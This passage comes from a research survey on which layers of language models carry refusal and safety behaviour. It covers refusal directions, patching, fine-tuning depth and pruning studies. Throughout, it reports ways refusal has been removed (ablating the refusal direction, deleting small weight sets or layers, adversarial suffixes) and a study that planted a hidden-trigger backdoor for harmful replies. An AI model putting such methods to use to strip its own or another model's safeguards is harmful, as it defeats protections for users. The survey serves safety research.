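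Chaudhury also used LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero, to predict the patching effect from how far apart the two models' activations were at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient (−0.18), so a larger difference there predicted a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference at layer 8 causes the improvement.

This experiment also provides little evidence about refusal specifically, because the 80 pairs mix helpfulness with harmlessness and neither reply in a pair has to be a refusal. It is unclear how much the result reflects preference training, because the paper describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned but labels it DPO in a figure.

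### Safe and unsafe features in Gemma

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* found the clearest signal in much higher layers of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's vector as a small number of active features chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as data privacy or moral judgement.

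The researchers compared feature activity on safe and unsafe responses and plotted the two groups at different depths. The groups overlapped in layers 0 to 6, began to separate in layers 7 to 14, and separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23. The separation weakened in the last two layers.

These features came from the pretrained model, so the plots cannot show what safety training changed. The plots also compare responses, whereas the first stage of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* compares questions. A response contains the refusal or the harmful answer itself, so the model has more differences to detect.

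A second experiment shows that how well a layer separates the groups is a poor guide to where to intervene. The researchers used features from individual layers to set the starting point for LoRA safety training, then measured the share of test replies that a judge rated safe. That share was 95.4% for both layer 5, where the groups overlapped, and layer 15, where they separated almost completely. It was 96.2% for layer 20.

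Using layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 together gave 96.8%, compared with 92.4% for all 26 layers and 87.6% for ordinary LoRA. Starting from these features helped in every case, and when only one layer was used, it made little difference which one.

### The refusal direction

Refusal can also have a recognizable form in the residual stream, whatever layers produce it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) looked for this form by subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. At layer $\ell$, with a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, the refusal direction is:

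$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h_\ell(x)$$

Researchers test the direction by removing it from the model's vectors or adding more of it. With $\hat r$ as the direction rescaled to length 1, the two changes are:

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h) \qquad\qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha \hat r$$

According to the summary in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, removing the direction suppressed refusal in every model Arditi and colleagues studied, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One direction can therefore control refusal, at least under these interventions.

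Weights at many depths can strengthen or weaken a single direction in the residual stream, so refusal does not have to depend on one layer.

Later work found more than one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a cone of directions, in which a few basic directions and their mixtures can each control refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites two more papers with similar findings, as well as evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

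The two findings are compatible because subtracting one average from another gives a single vector, however many directions matter. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* proves that if safety occupies a space of $r$ dimensions, this method recovers only one of them, and its error under the paper's measure is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$. Collecting more prompts does not reduce that error.

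### Whether the training method changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues used refusal directions to test whether different kinds of safety training produce different internal mechanisms. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reference model.

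The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come partly from the data.

The resulting models also behaved very differently. Of 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, 34.3% succeeded against Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after reasoning training and 1.2% after ORPO. An internal difference between these models could therefore reflect how well they learned to refuse, and not just how they were trained.

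In all three model families, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning training. The size of the direction, relative to the average size of the vectors at that layer, followed a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen. After ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, it peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen, but after reasoning training it rose gradually with no sharp peak. Gemma was an exception because its direction after ORPO was unusually large in the late layers.

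The peak may be absent because a model trained to reason first can arrive at a refusal after its reply begins, leaving less refusal to measure at the start. Even so, the result shows that a model's architecture alone does not determine the depth of refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues also patched activations using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and the effect on refusal peaked in late layers in every model. In Llama, after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, the effect was lowest at layer 12 and rose from there. They interpret this to mean that early layers detect harm and later layers produce the refusal.

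A late peak is weak evidence for that interpretation, because patches near the output tend to have large effects anyway. A steering test gives better evidence that the late layers are not the best place to intervene. The researchers added the refusal direction either at the five layers where it was largest or at the five where patching had the largest effects, then measured attack success on 250 harmful prompts.

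In Gemma with reasoning training, steering at layers 22 to 26 reduced attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the layers that patching selected. In Qwen with ordinary fine-tuning, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. In these tests, as in Hase and colleagues' work on facts, the location of the largest patching effect was a poor guide to where a change would work best.

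Within the late layers, the important components varied with the training method. In Llama, one attention head at layer 30 had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After reasoning training, the MLP at layer 31 had the largest effect and promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

The researchers examined components only in the five layers with the largest patching effects, so they could not have found important attention heads or MLPs lower down. Component rankings were also unstable in some models. When they resampled the prompts for Gemma after ORPO, the new rankings had a correlation of only 0.39.

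### How far the instruments explain the disagreement

Papers often describe a result as "middle" or "late", but they don't use these labels consistently. Nguyen and colleagues call layers 22 to 27 of 32 "mid-layers", while the middle band in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* ends at layer 12 of 32. The table therefore gives each result as a layer number and as a fraction of the model's layers. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, which can shift a fraction by up to about 0.06 in the smallest model.

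| Study | Instrument | Model | Layers found | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | Gap between prompt vectors, then scaling a run of layers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Transplanting MLP blocks | Qwen pair; Llama pair | 8–11 of 28; 8–11 of 32 | 0.29–0.39; 0.25–0.34 |
| *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* | Scaling single layers, from 11 up | Llama 3 | 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
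| Li and colleagues | Scaling a run of layers, three prompt sets | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Upper end at 13, 16 or 28 of 32 | 0.41, 0.50 or 0.88 |
| Chaudhury | Patching from tuned to base model | Llama-3.2-1B | 8 of 16 | 0.50 |
| *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* | Separation of features on safe and unsafe responses | Gemma-2-2B | 15–23 of 26 | 0.58–0.88 |
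| Nguyen and colleagues | Size of the refusal direction | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 27–31 of 42 | 0.64–0.74 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Patching between harmful and harmless prompts | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 37–41 of 42 | 0.88–0.98 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence that the choice of measure affects which layers are identified. Both rows describe the same trained model, but one measure identifies layers about ten places higher than the other.

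A single process could produce most of the results in the table. Suppose a model begins to distinguish harmful requests a fifth of the way through its layers, strengthens that signal over the next half of the network, and turns it into the first words of a refusal near the top. Measuring where the signal first appears would then point to early layers, measuring its size would point to later ones, and patching would point mostly to the last layers. Deleting an early layer could also stop refusal by depriving every later layer of the signal, which may be why some pruning studies point to early layers. The final-layer changes that Guo and colleagues found come from a different comparison, in which benign fine-tuning weakened refusal in a model that already refused.

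Differences in measurement method cannot explain all the variation in these results. The same transplant method pointed to different halves of the network in the Qwen and Llama pairs, and the same scaling method gave a different upper end to the layer range when the prompts changed. Reasoning training also removed the peak in the refusal direction that the other two training methods produced in Llama and Qwen.

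Only the transplants and Chaudhury's patches compare models with and without the later training. In both, the strongest effect is between a quarter and a half of the way up the model, but the transplant result rests on a difference of one or two refusals, and Chaudhury did not test refusal directly. No study in the table applies all these methods to the same models before and after safety training, with the same prompts. Researchers would need to do that to separate the effects of method, model and prompts.

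## Why fine-tuning changes some layers more than others

Fine-tuning can change some layers more than others for reasons unrelated to safety. Layers near the output may receive a stronger training signal, the training objective may require changes at a particular depth, some layers may already handle the information that the new task needs, and the architecture may concentrate or spread the changes. If every kind of fine-tuning mostly alters the upper layers, then large changes there after safety training are weak evidence that refusal depends on those layers.

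### Stronger gradients near the output

Training measures the error at the model's output, called the loss, and works backwards. The gradient $g_\ell$ gives the effect on the loss of a small change in the residual stream after layer $\ell$. To find the gradient one layer lower, the algorithm multiplies by the layer's Jacobian $J_\ell$, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to its input:

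$$g_{\ell-1} = J_\ell^\top g_\ell$$

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's Jacobian in turn, so if each multiplication shrinks the gradient, the lowest layers get the weakest signal. *LAARA* (2026) proves that gradients do not grow on the way down under certain limits on the weights and activation functions. The proof bounds the size of each Jacobian by a constant $\beta\gamma$, so $\|g_{\ell-1}\| \le \beta\gamma\,\|g_\ell\|$, which rules out growth only when $\beta\gamma$ is at most 1. Real transformers can exceed this limit because adding a layer's output to the residual stream adds an identity matrix to the Jacobian.

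Measured gradients tend to be larger in the upper layers, but this depends on the task. *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025) found larger gradients in the upper layers of LLaMA-1B during pretraining. In Qwen-2-0.5B, *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that upper-layer gradients stayed high during fine-tuning on ARC-C, a set of science questions, but were much lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

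The optimizers that usually train language models scale down updates to weights with large gradients. This cancels part of the difference between layers, so a larger gradient does not always produce a larger update. To find out whether uneven updates explain why some layers change more than others, a researcher has to control the updates directly.

### Change toward the output in 189 of 190 runs

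Billa did this in a study of 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. The models included encoders such as BERT, which read text in both directions, and decoders such as GPT-2, which generate text from left to right, as chat models do. They also included Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. Both replace attention with a running state that they update at each token.

Billa trained 38 combinations of nine smaller models and their objectives under each of five ordinary conditions, for 190 standard runs. The conditions were a learning rate that falls toward the input, a single learning rate, LoRA, fixed normalization weights, and a fixed lower half of the network. The other 50 runs were 20 with the equal-step control described below, 16 repeats with new random seeds, and 14 on six larger models.

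For each run, Billa measured the Procrustes distance between the model's representations before and after training at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way up. A straight line fitted to the seven distances gives the slope $\alpha$:

$$\Delta(d) = \alpha d + \beta$$

A positive slope means that change increases toward the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs, and the one exception was close to zero (−0.03). It was also positive in all 12 standard runs on the larger models.

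Two of the five conditions favour larger changes toward the output. One freezes the lower half of the network, which prevents most change there. The other reduces the learning rate by 5% per layer from top to bottom, so the bottom layer of a 12-layer model learns at about 57% of the top layer's rate. But change also increased toward the output in runs with a single learning rate, so these choices cannot explain the whole pattern.

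### Giving every layer the same relative update

Billa's equal-step control rescales each layer's update $\Delta W_\ell$ after every training step:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \tau\,\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Every layer then moves by 0.1% of the size of its weights, in the direction the optimizer computed. If larger updates near the output caused the whole pattern, the slope should disappear.

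Billa tried this on five transformers with two designs. In a sequential block, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP read the same vector. Leaving out normalization, the two designs are:

$$\text{sequential:}\quad u = h + \text{Attn}(h), \quad h' = u + \text{MLP}(u)$$

$$\text{parallel:}\quad h' = h + \text{Attn}(h) + \text{MLP}(h)$$

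The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in most refusal studies use sequential blocks.

Each model had four objectives. Two were forms of word prediction, and the other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, were contrastive objectives, which train a model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same sentence. Each cell in the table gives the slope under standard training, then the slope under the equal-step control.

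| Model | Blocks | Word prediction | Missing spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
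| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks. Billa counts 2 of 8 with parallel blocks, both in CodeGen, but leaves out Pythia's slope on missing spans, which is positive at 0.018 but only a tenth of its standard value.

Both failures with sequential blocks involved SimCSE. Billa suggests that contrastive objectives produce almost no gradient in the lower layers of decoders. The control then magnifies that small gradient to a full-sized update, so those layers receive mostly noise. In OPT, SimCSE training under the control produced a distance of 1.19 at 10% depth, out of a maximum of about 1.41, which left little room for change to increase toward the output.

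The difference between the two designs did not hold at a larger scale. Billa repeated the word-prediction runs, and the slopes under the control were 0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B. The parallel model now had the larger slope, which reverses the earlier order, although Billa describes the gap as narrowing. With only one run per model, these results cannot establish a trend with size.

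The control can show a positive slope even if upper layers are not naturally easier to change, because equal updates to every layer accumulate in the residual stream. If every layer adds an unrelated change of size $\varepsilon$, the total after $\ell$ layers is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ell}$, which is twice as large after layer 12 as after layer 3. Growth in the residual stream can offset some of this increase, because Procrustes distance ignores overall scale.

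Change can also vary with depth when the slope is zero. In Pythia-160m's word-prediction run, the distance rose from 0.37 at 10% depth to 0.96 at 40%, then fell to 0.48 at the output. The seven distances added up to about five times their total under standard training, although Billa chose $\tau$ to keep total change comparable. Some of the difference in slope may therefore come from the much larger total change.

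The five models also differ in their training data, tokenizers and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Billa notes that a causal claim would need models that differ only in block type.

None of the objectives was safety training or instruction tuning, and all the training text came from Wikipedia. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, but the largest one tested with the equal-step control had 1.4 billion. The study shows that change can concentrate near the output without any safety training, but it doesn't show how much of the change after safety training has the same cause.

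### How much of the change is in the final layer

Billa also added up the change at the seven depths, measured as $1 - \text{CKA}$, and calculated the final layer's share of the total. That share was 42% in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2. The two parallel decoders, Pythia (47%) and CodeGen (56%), were closer to BERT. Mamba's share was 69%.

Much of the contrast depends on the measure. In GPT-2's standard word-prediction run, the final layer accounts for 99% of the change by CKA but 62% by Procrustes distance. The figures are 100% and 56% for OPT-125m, and 44% and 27% for BERT-base. CKA gives little weight to small changes, so the lower layers look almost unchanged. Even by Procrustes distance, GPT-2's change is more concentrated in the final layer than BERT's, but fine-tuning also changed GPT-2's lower layers.

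### The training objective

Billa tested whether change is more concentrated near the output when the new objective is further from pretraining. To measure this objective distance without any training, Billa ran the same text through the pretrained model under two objectives, recorded the gradients at the final layer, and calculated the Procrustes distance between the two sets of gradients.

In eight of the nine smaller models, objectives further from pretraining tended to have steeper slopes. For GPT-2, the average slope was 0.47 for ordinary word prediction and 0.87 for SimCSE, the most distant objective. By a sign test, the probability of such agreement by chance is about 0.039. But each model had only four or five objectives, and the test treats the models as independent even though they shared objectives and text.

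The training task affected the slope, as did distance. BERT-base had its steepest slope, 1.09, when it learned to judge whether one sentence followed another. Before training, it answered "yes" for 88% of pairs, though "yes" was correct for only half, so most of the corrections pushed in the same direction. Safety training might produce a similarly consistent signal, because many refusals begin with the same few words, but Billa did not test this.

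The distance measure is also hard to apply to safety training. Supervised safety fine-tuning changes the training text but keeps the next-token objective from pretraining, so its distance is zero by Billa's definition. DPO, however, uses a different objective.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared objectives more directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each one on the same set of solutions to mathematics problems, using LoRA on the attention weights only. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that dropped or reweighted wrong answers changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.97. DPO's change was nearly perpendicular to theirs, at about 0.06.

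A third method, offline GRPO, scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. About 55% of its update in the middle layers was perpendicular to the supervised update, compared with 79 to 86% in the last five layers. This suggests that the training objective affects the upper layers most. However, the researchers attribute some of the divergence in the last three layers to very small LoRA updates there rather than to the objectives.

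The DPO result is harder to interpret because DPO used a tenth of the other methods' learning rate and about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods used about 75,000 examples. A tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the similarity between two supervised updates to about 0.55. Even with the same objective and settings, changing the random seed reduced the similarity to between 0.07 and 0.36, although the updated models behaved much the same. Updates that differ in direction are therefore weak evidence that a model learned different things from two objectives.

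### What each layer already does

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* that the same layers tend to matter most whatever data a chat model is fine-tuned on. They trained five chat models on five datasets of instructions, mathematics problems and general questions. They then restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the error on test data rose. Layer rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.61 to 0.87, depending on the model.

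This test measures how much the new skill depends on the changes in a layer. The skill can depend heavily on small changes, which may be why the test points to different layers than Billa's distances do.

The researchers could also predict the important layers before fine-tuning. For each layer, they calculated the average CKA between its representation and those of its neighbours. A low value means the representation changes quickly at that depth. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it changed quickly at layers 8 to 14 of 32 and little after layer 15. Across the five chat models, layers with lower CKA mattered more after fine-tuning, with correlations from −0.51 to −0.97.

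In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the correlations ranged from only −0.31 to 0.15. The base and chat versions have the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain the difference, although Liu and colleagues call the important layers intrinsic to it. Chat training, which includes safety training, seems to have created or strengthened the correlation. Safety training usually starts from a base model or an early fine-tuned version, so these results are more useful for predicting how later fine-tuning will change a chat model than for inferring which layers safety training first changed.

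Liu and colleagues also tested whether protecting these layers limits harmful fine-tuning. They trained chat models to give harmful replies when a prompt contained a hidden trigger, and held five layers fixed in some runs. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst harmfulness score to the following shares of replies:

| Layers held fixed | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 74.3% |
| Five predicted to matter least | 17.7% | 51.7% |
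| Five predicted to matter most | 9.0% | 42.7% |

Choosing the layers by their predicted importance helped, but freezing any five layers gave much of the benefit. Freezing the important layers probably slows all learning, not just learning from harmful data, because the model learned from harmless data faster when the researchers trained only those layers than when they trained only the unimportant ones. The training also lasted only one pass through the data, and a longer attack might have succeeded by changing the other layers.

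### Where training changes most and where it helps most

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found changes in the late layers of models much larger than Billa's. They compared base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and of Mistral-7B. They chose these models because the fine-tuned versions had not been trained with RLHF or DPO. In OLMo2-32B, the CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

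They also fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how much the weights changed. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the final layer. These figures cover only attention weights and are not scaled by the size of each layer's weights.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels down from the output, but they did not test this by equalizing the updates. Billa's results suggest that larger updates are at most part of the explanation in sequential models.

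The layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the second fifth of OLMo2-7B's layers, the model got 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they applied it to every layer. They also divided OLMo2-13B's layers into ten equal groups, in order, and trained one group at a time. Accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, was 47.7% when they trained the fifth group and 38.2% when they trained the last. None of their tests measured whether the models refused harmful requests.

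Preference training gave a different result. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained only the bottom layer or only the top layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Training the bottom layer gave a length-adjusted win rate of 14.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, while training the top layer gave 4.0%. But in Zhao and colleagues' mathematics tests, training only the bottom fifth of OLMo2-13B gave worse results than training every layer. The best depth to train seems to depend on the objective, the model or both.

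### What comparisons of architectures can show

Transformers normalize vectors to control their size, and where they do this could affect which layers fine-tuning changes most. *Peri-LN* (2025) compares the main options during pretraining. Normalizing the residual stream, called post-LN, can make gradients vanish before they reach the lower layers. Normalizing only the inputs to attention and the MLP, called pre-LN, lets values in the residual stream grow with depth. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding them to the stream.

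Both problems could make fine-tuning uneven across layers. Vanishing gradients would leave the lower layers with little signal. A growing residual stream would make an addition of the same size matter less near the output. BERT uses post-LN and GPT-2 uses pre-LN, which could also help explain why their shares differ (42% and 99%). Billa's runs with fixed normalization weights don't show whether it does, because they didn't change where normalization is applied.

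In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Safety training could change the router, the experts or both, so a layer number locates the change less precisely than it does in a model with ordinary MLPs. *RASET* (2026) gives a model the same harmful prompt with either a refusal or a compliant reply, and checks whether the router selects different experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) trains selected "safety-critical" experts to refuse, then trains the router to keep its choices consistent. To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would also have to give the same safety training to a model with ordinary MLPs that was pretrained on the same data.

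Refusal may have a similar internal form even in models without attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with a state-space model, a recurrent network and a hybrid. A rotation was enough to transfer a probe for harmful requests from Llama to each of the other three designs. In every design, they got the most usable refusal direction from what a layer was about to add to the residual stream, not from the accumulated stream.

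The models Bosco and Srinivasan compared differ in training data as well as architecture, so their study does not isolate the effect of architecture either. A shared representation of harm might also come mostly from pretraining, as Lee and colleagues' probes of base models suggest. Bosco and Srinivasan's study compares finished models, so it cannot show which layers safety training changed.

The models closest to a matched pair are Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B, which replaces attention with a recurrent component in three of every four layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes nearly the same pretraining for both. It also describes smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, that were trained on identical data and differed only in architecture. The developers applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid. They compared the two designs on efficiency and ability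 but not on safety, so no one has yet run a controlled test of how architecture affects the depth of safety training.

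## What happens to refusal when layers or weights are removed

Removing part of a model and checking whether the model still refuses directly tests whether refusal depends on that part. Researchers have done this in three ways. Layer pruning deletes whole layers. Weight pruning keeps every layer but sets chosen weights to zero. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) left the weights unchanged and ran models for fewer steps.

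Damage to the whole model can also reduce refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) therefore counts a loss of refusal as selective only if the model switches from refusing harmful requests to giving coherent harmful answers, without a similar decline on harmless requests. If the model can no longer write sensible text about anything, the damage is general.

### How broken text can pass for safety

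A model that writes nonsense gives no usable harmful answers, so general damage can look like safety. In *Mask2Shield* (2026), researchers deleted the neurons most strongly associated with refusal from a model they had trained to resist such deletion. With 5% of the neurons gone, the model complied with only 18 of 313 harmful requests, but another model judged just 213 of the 313 replies valid. With 10% gone, no reply was valid, so the compliance rate was meaningless.

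Toxicity scores have the same weakness. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, found that toxicity fell at high levels of pruning, but warn that the text may have been rated less toxic because it was flat and incoherent. Incoherent text can also resemble a refusal, so *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores safety and coherence separately.

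### Deleting whole layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) used layer pruning in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* to find the layers that matter most for refusing harmful requests that contain no jailbreak wording. For each of 100 requests, they deleted a run of neighbouring layers, up to half the model. When the pruned model gave a harmful answer, they recorded the deleted layers as candidate safety layers. They then classed the candidates that came up most often across requests as the safety layers.

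In all four models, the layers identified were mostly early ones, such as layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Later layers were rarely among them. But the method can remove a different set of layers for each request, so it doesn't show that removing any single set ends refusal and leaves a useful model. A search that starts at layer 1 and stops at its first success can also favour early layers.

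*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a narrower test that removed attention from one layer at a time in a 40-layer model. Refusal fell by 30 percentage points or more only at the input layer, where it dropped from 100% to 69% on 16 prompts and coherence was also only 0.69. The paper attributes this result to the layer's role in general early processing. The test did not cover MLPs, so they could still contain safety layers like those Zhao and colleagues describe.

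Few studies have tested refusal in chat models after deleting whole layers. Dhoka and colleagues did so with four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before the deletions and 29% to 51% afterward.

Azizi and colleagues take the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, subtract the share of harmless prompts it refuses, and call the result the refusal gap. This gap is twice the amount by which Dhoka and colleagues' safety score exceeds 0.5, so the gap and that excess shrink by the same proportion. For each ability, the table shows the share of the original model's score that remained after pruning. The score for refusal is the refusal gap.

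| Model | Layers deleted | Refusal gap | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12, 13 of 16 | 39% | 43% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16, 24–26 of 28 | 37% | 20% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6, 20–22 of 24 | 29% | 33% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8, 13 of 16 | 64% | 66% | 2% |

Refusal survived better than mathematics in every model, and about as well as instruction following in three of the four. This pattern looks like general damage to the models. The experiment is also a poor test of the early safety layers, because most of the pruned layers were in the upper half of each network. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the pruned models' answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so some of the lost refusals may have been replaced by useless text.

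Healing, the short fine-tuning after pruning, also affected refusal. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of safe ones. After healing on data with no safety examples, the pruned model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of safe ones. Both rates fell by similar amounts, so the refusal gap between them barely changed, from 46 points to 44.

### Skipping layers for some tokens

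Some systems save computation by skipping different layers for different tokens. They add small trained components that choose which layers to skip and help the model work without those layers. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two such systems on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The full model gave unsafe responses to 8.33% of harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised requests. The rate rose to 41.67% with FlexiDepth, which can skip whole layers from 17 to 32, and to 31.25% with DiffSkip, which skips only MLPs.

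Restoring skipped layers while the model read the prompt reduced unsafe responses more consistently than restoring them while it wrote the answer. But restoring a single layer sometimes increased unsafe responses, so the number of layers in use doesn't reliably predict safety. Running or skipping one later layer could change whether the response was safe, even though harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers.

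Li and Harris then trained their own system to choose layers using feedback on the safety of complete responses. It used 24.5% less computation than FlexiDepth and lowered the unsafe rate to 30.21%. That is still more than three times the full model's rate and barely below DiffSkip's.

Stopping at an early layer does not always make a model easier to misuse. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added exits to two Llama models so that each could answer from an intermediate layer. Automated jailbreak attacks succeeded less often at the earliest exit than at full depth. The success rate fell from 28% to between 2% and 4% in the Llama 3 model, but by only 8 percentage points in the Llama 2 model. The early exits were also less capable, and the paper describes the underlying models both as safety-aligned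 and as pretrained, so the lower rates may have little to do with refusal.

### Deleting individual weights

How much refusal a model loses when its weights are pruned depends on how researchers choose the weights. Pruning a large share of them can leave refusal mostly intact, while pruning a tiny share can greatly reduce it.

Ordinary pruning tries to keep the weights that matter most for the model's output. Wanda, a common method, scores each weight by its size and the typical size of its input:

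$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this method to delete the lowest-scoring half of the weights in two Llama chat models. The share of plain harmful requests that got past refusal rose from 16% to 17% in Llama 2, and from 1% to at most 4% in Llama 3. With adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a prompt to defeat refusal, the share rose more, from 9% to as much as 24% in Llama 2 and from 1% to as much as 13% in Llama 3. Deleting the smallest weights regardless of their inputs raised the rate for plain requests in Llama 2 to 60%. These figures count every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so broken text may account for part of the rise.

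A single refusal direction still controlled refusal in every pruned model, but the layer that gave the most effective direction sometimes changed, for example from layer 14 to layer 12 in Llama 2. Chhabra and Khalili link such shifts to lower safety, but in their results for Wanda, the version whose layer changed was at least as safe on every test as the version whose layer stayed the same, in both model families. The weights in the versions whose layer changed had also been scored using refusals rather than ordinary instructions, which may be why those versions were safer.

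Researchers use targeted pruning to find the weights that refusal depends on. In the best-known result, Wei and colleagues (2024) traced safety to under 3% of a model's weights, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by Azizi and colleagues, removing those weights restored harmful compliance and left general ability intact. Refusal can therefore depend on a small part of a network without depending on whole layers.

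The 3% is not the only set of weights whose deletion removes refusal. Orgad and colleagues used a different selection method and removed refusal by deleting about 1/2,600 as many weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%, though deleting either had similar effects on behaviour. Refusal seems to depend on many weights working together, so deleting quite different sets can stop it.

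*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that silencing 0.1% of MLP activations reduced refusal by 32 to 85 percentage points across eight models, while the replies stayed coherent. However, on a scale that also rates the quality of harmful answers, scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Many of the lost refusals were apparently replaced by answers of little use.

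### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

Pruning can also make a model safer. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that help a model write harmful responses once its refusal has failed. They collected such responses from jailbroken copies of each model and scored every weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

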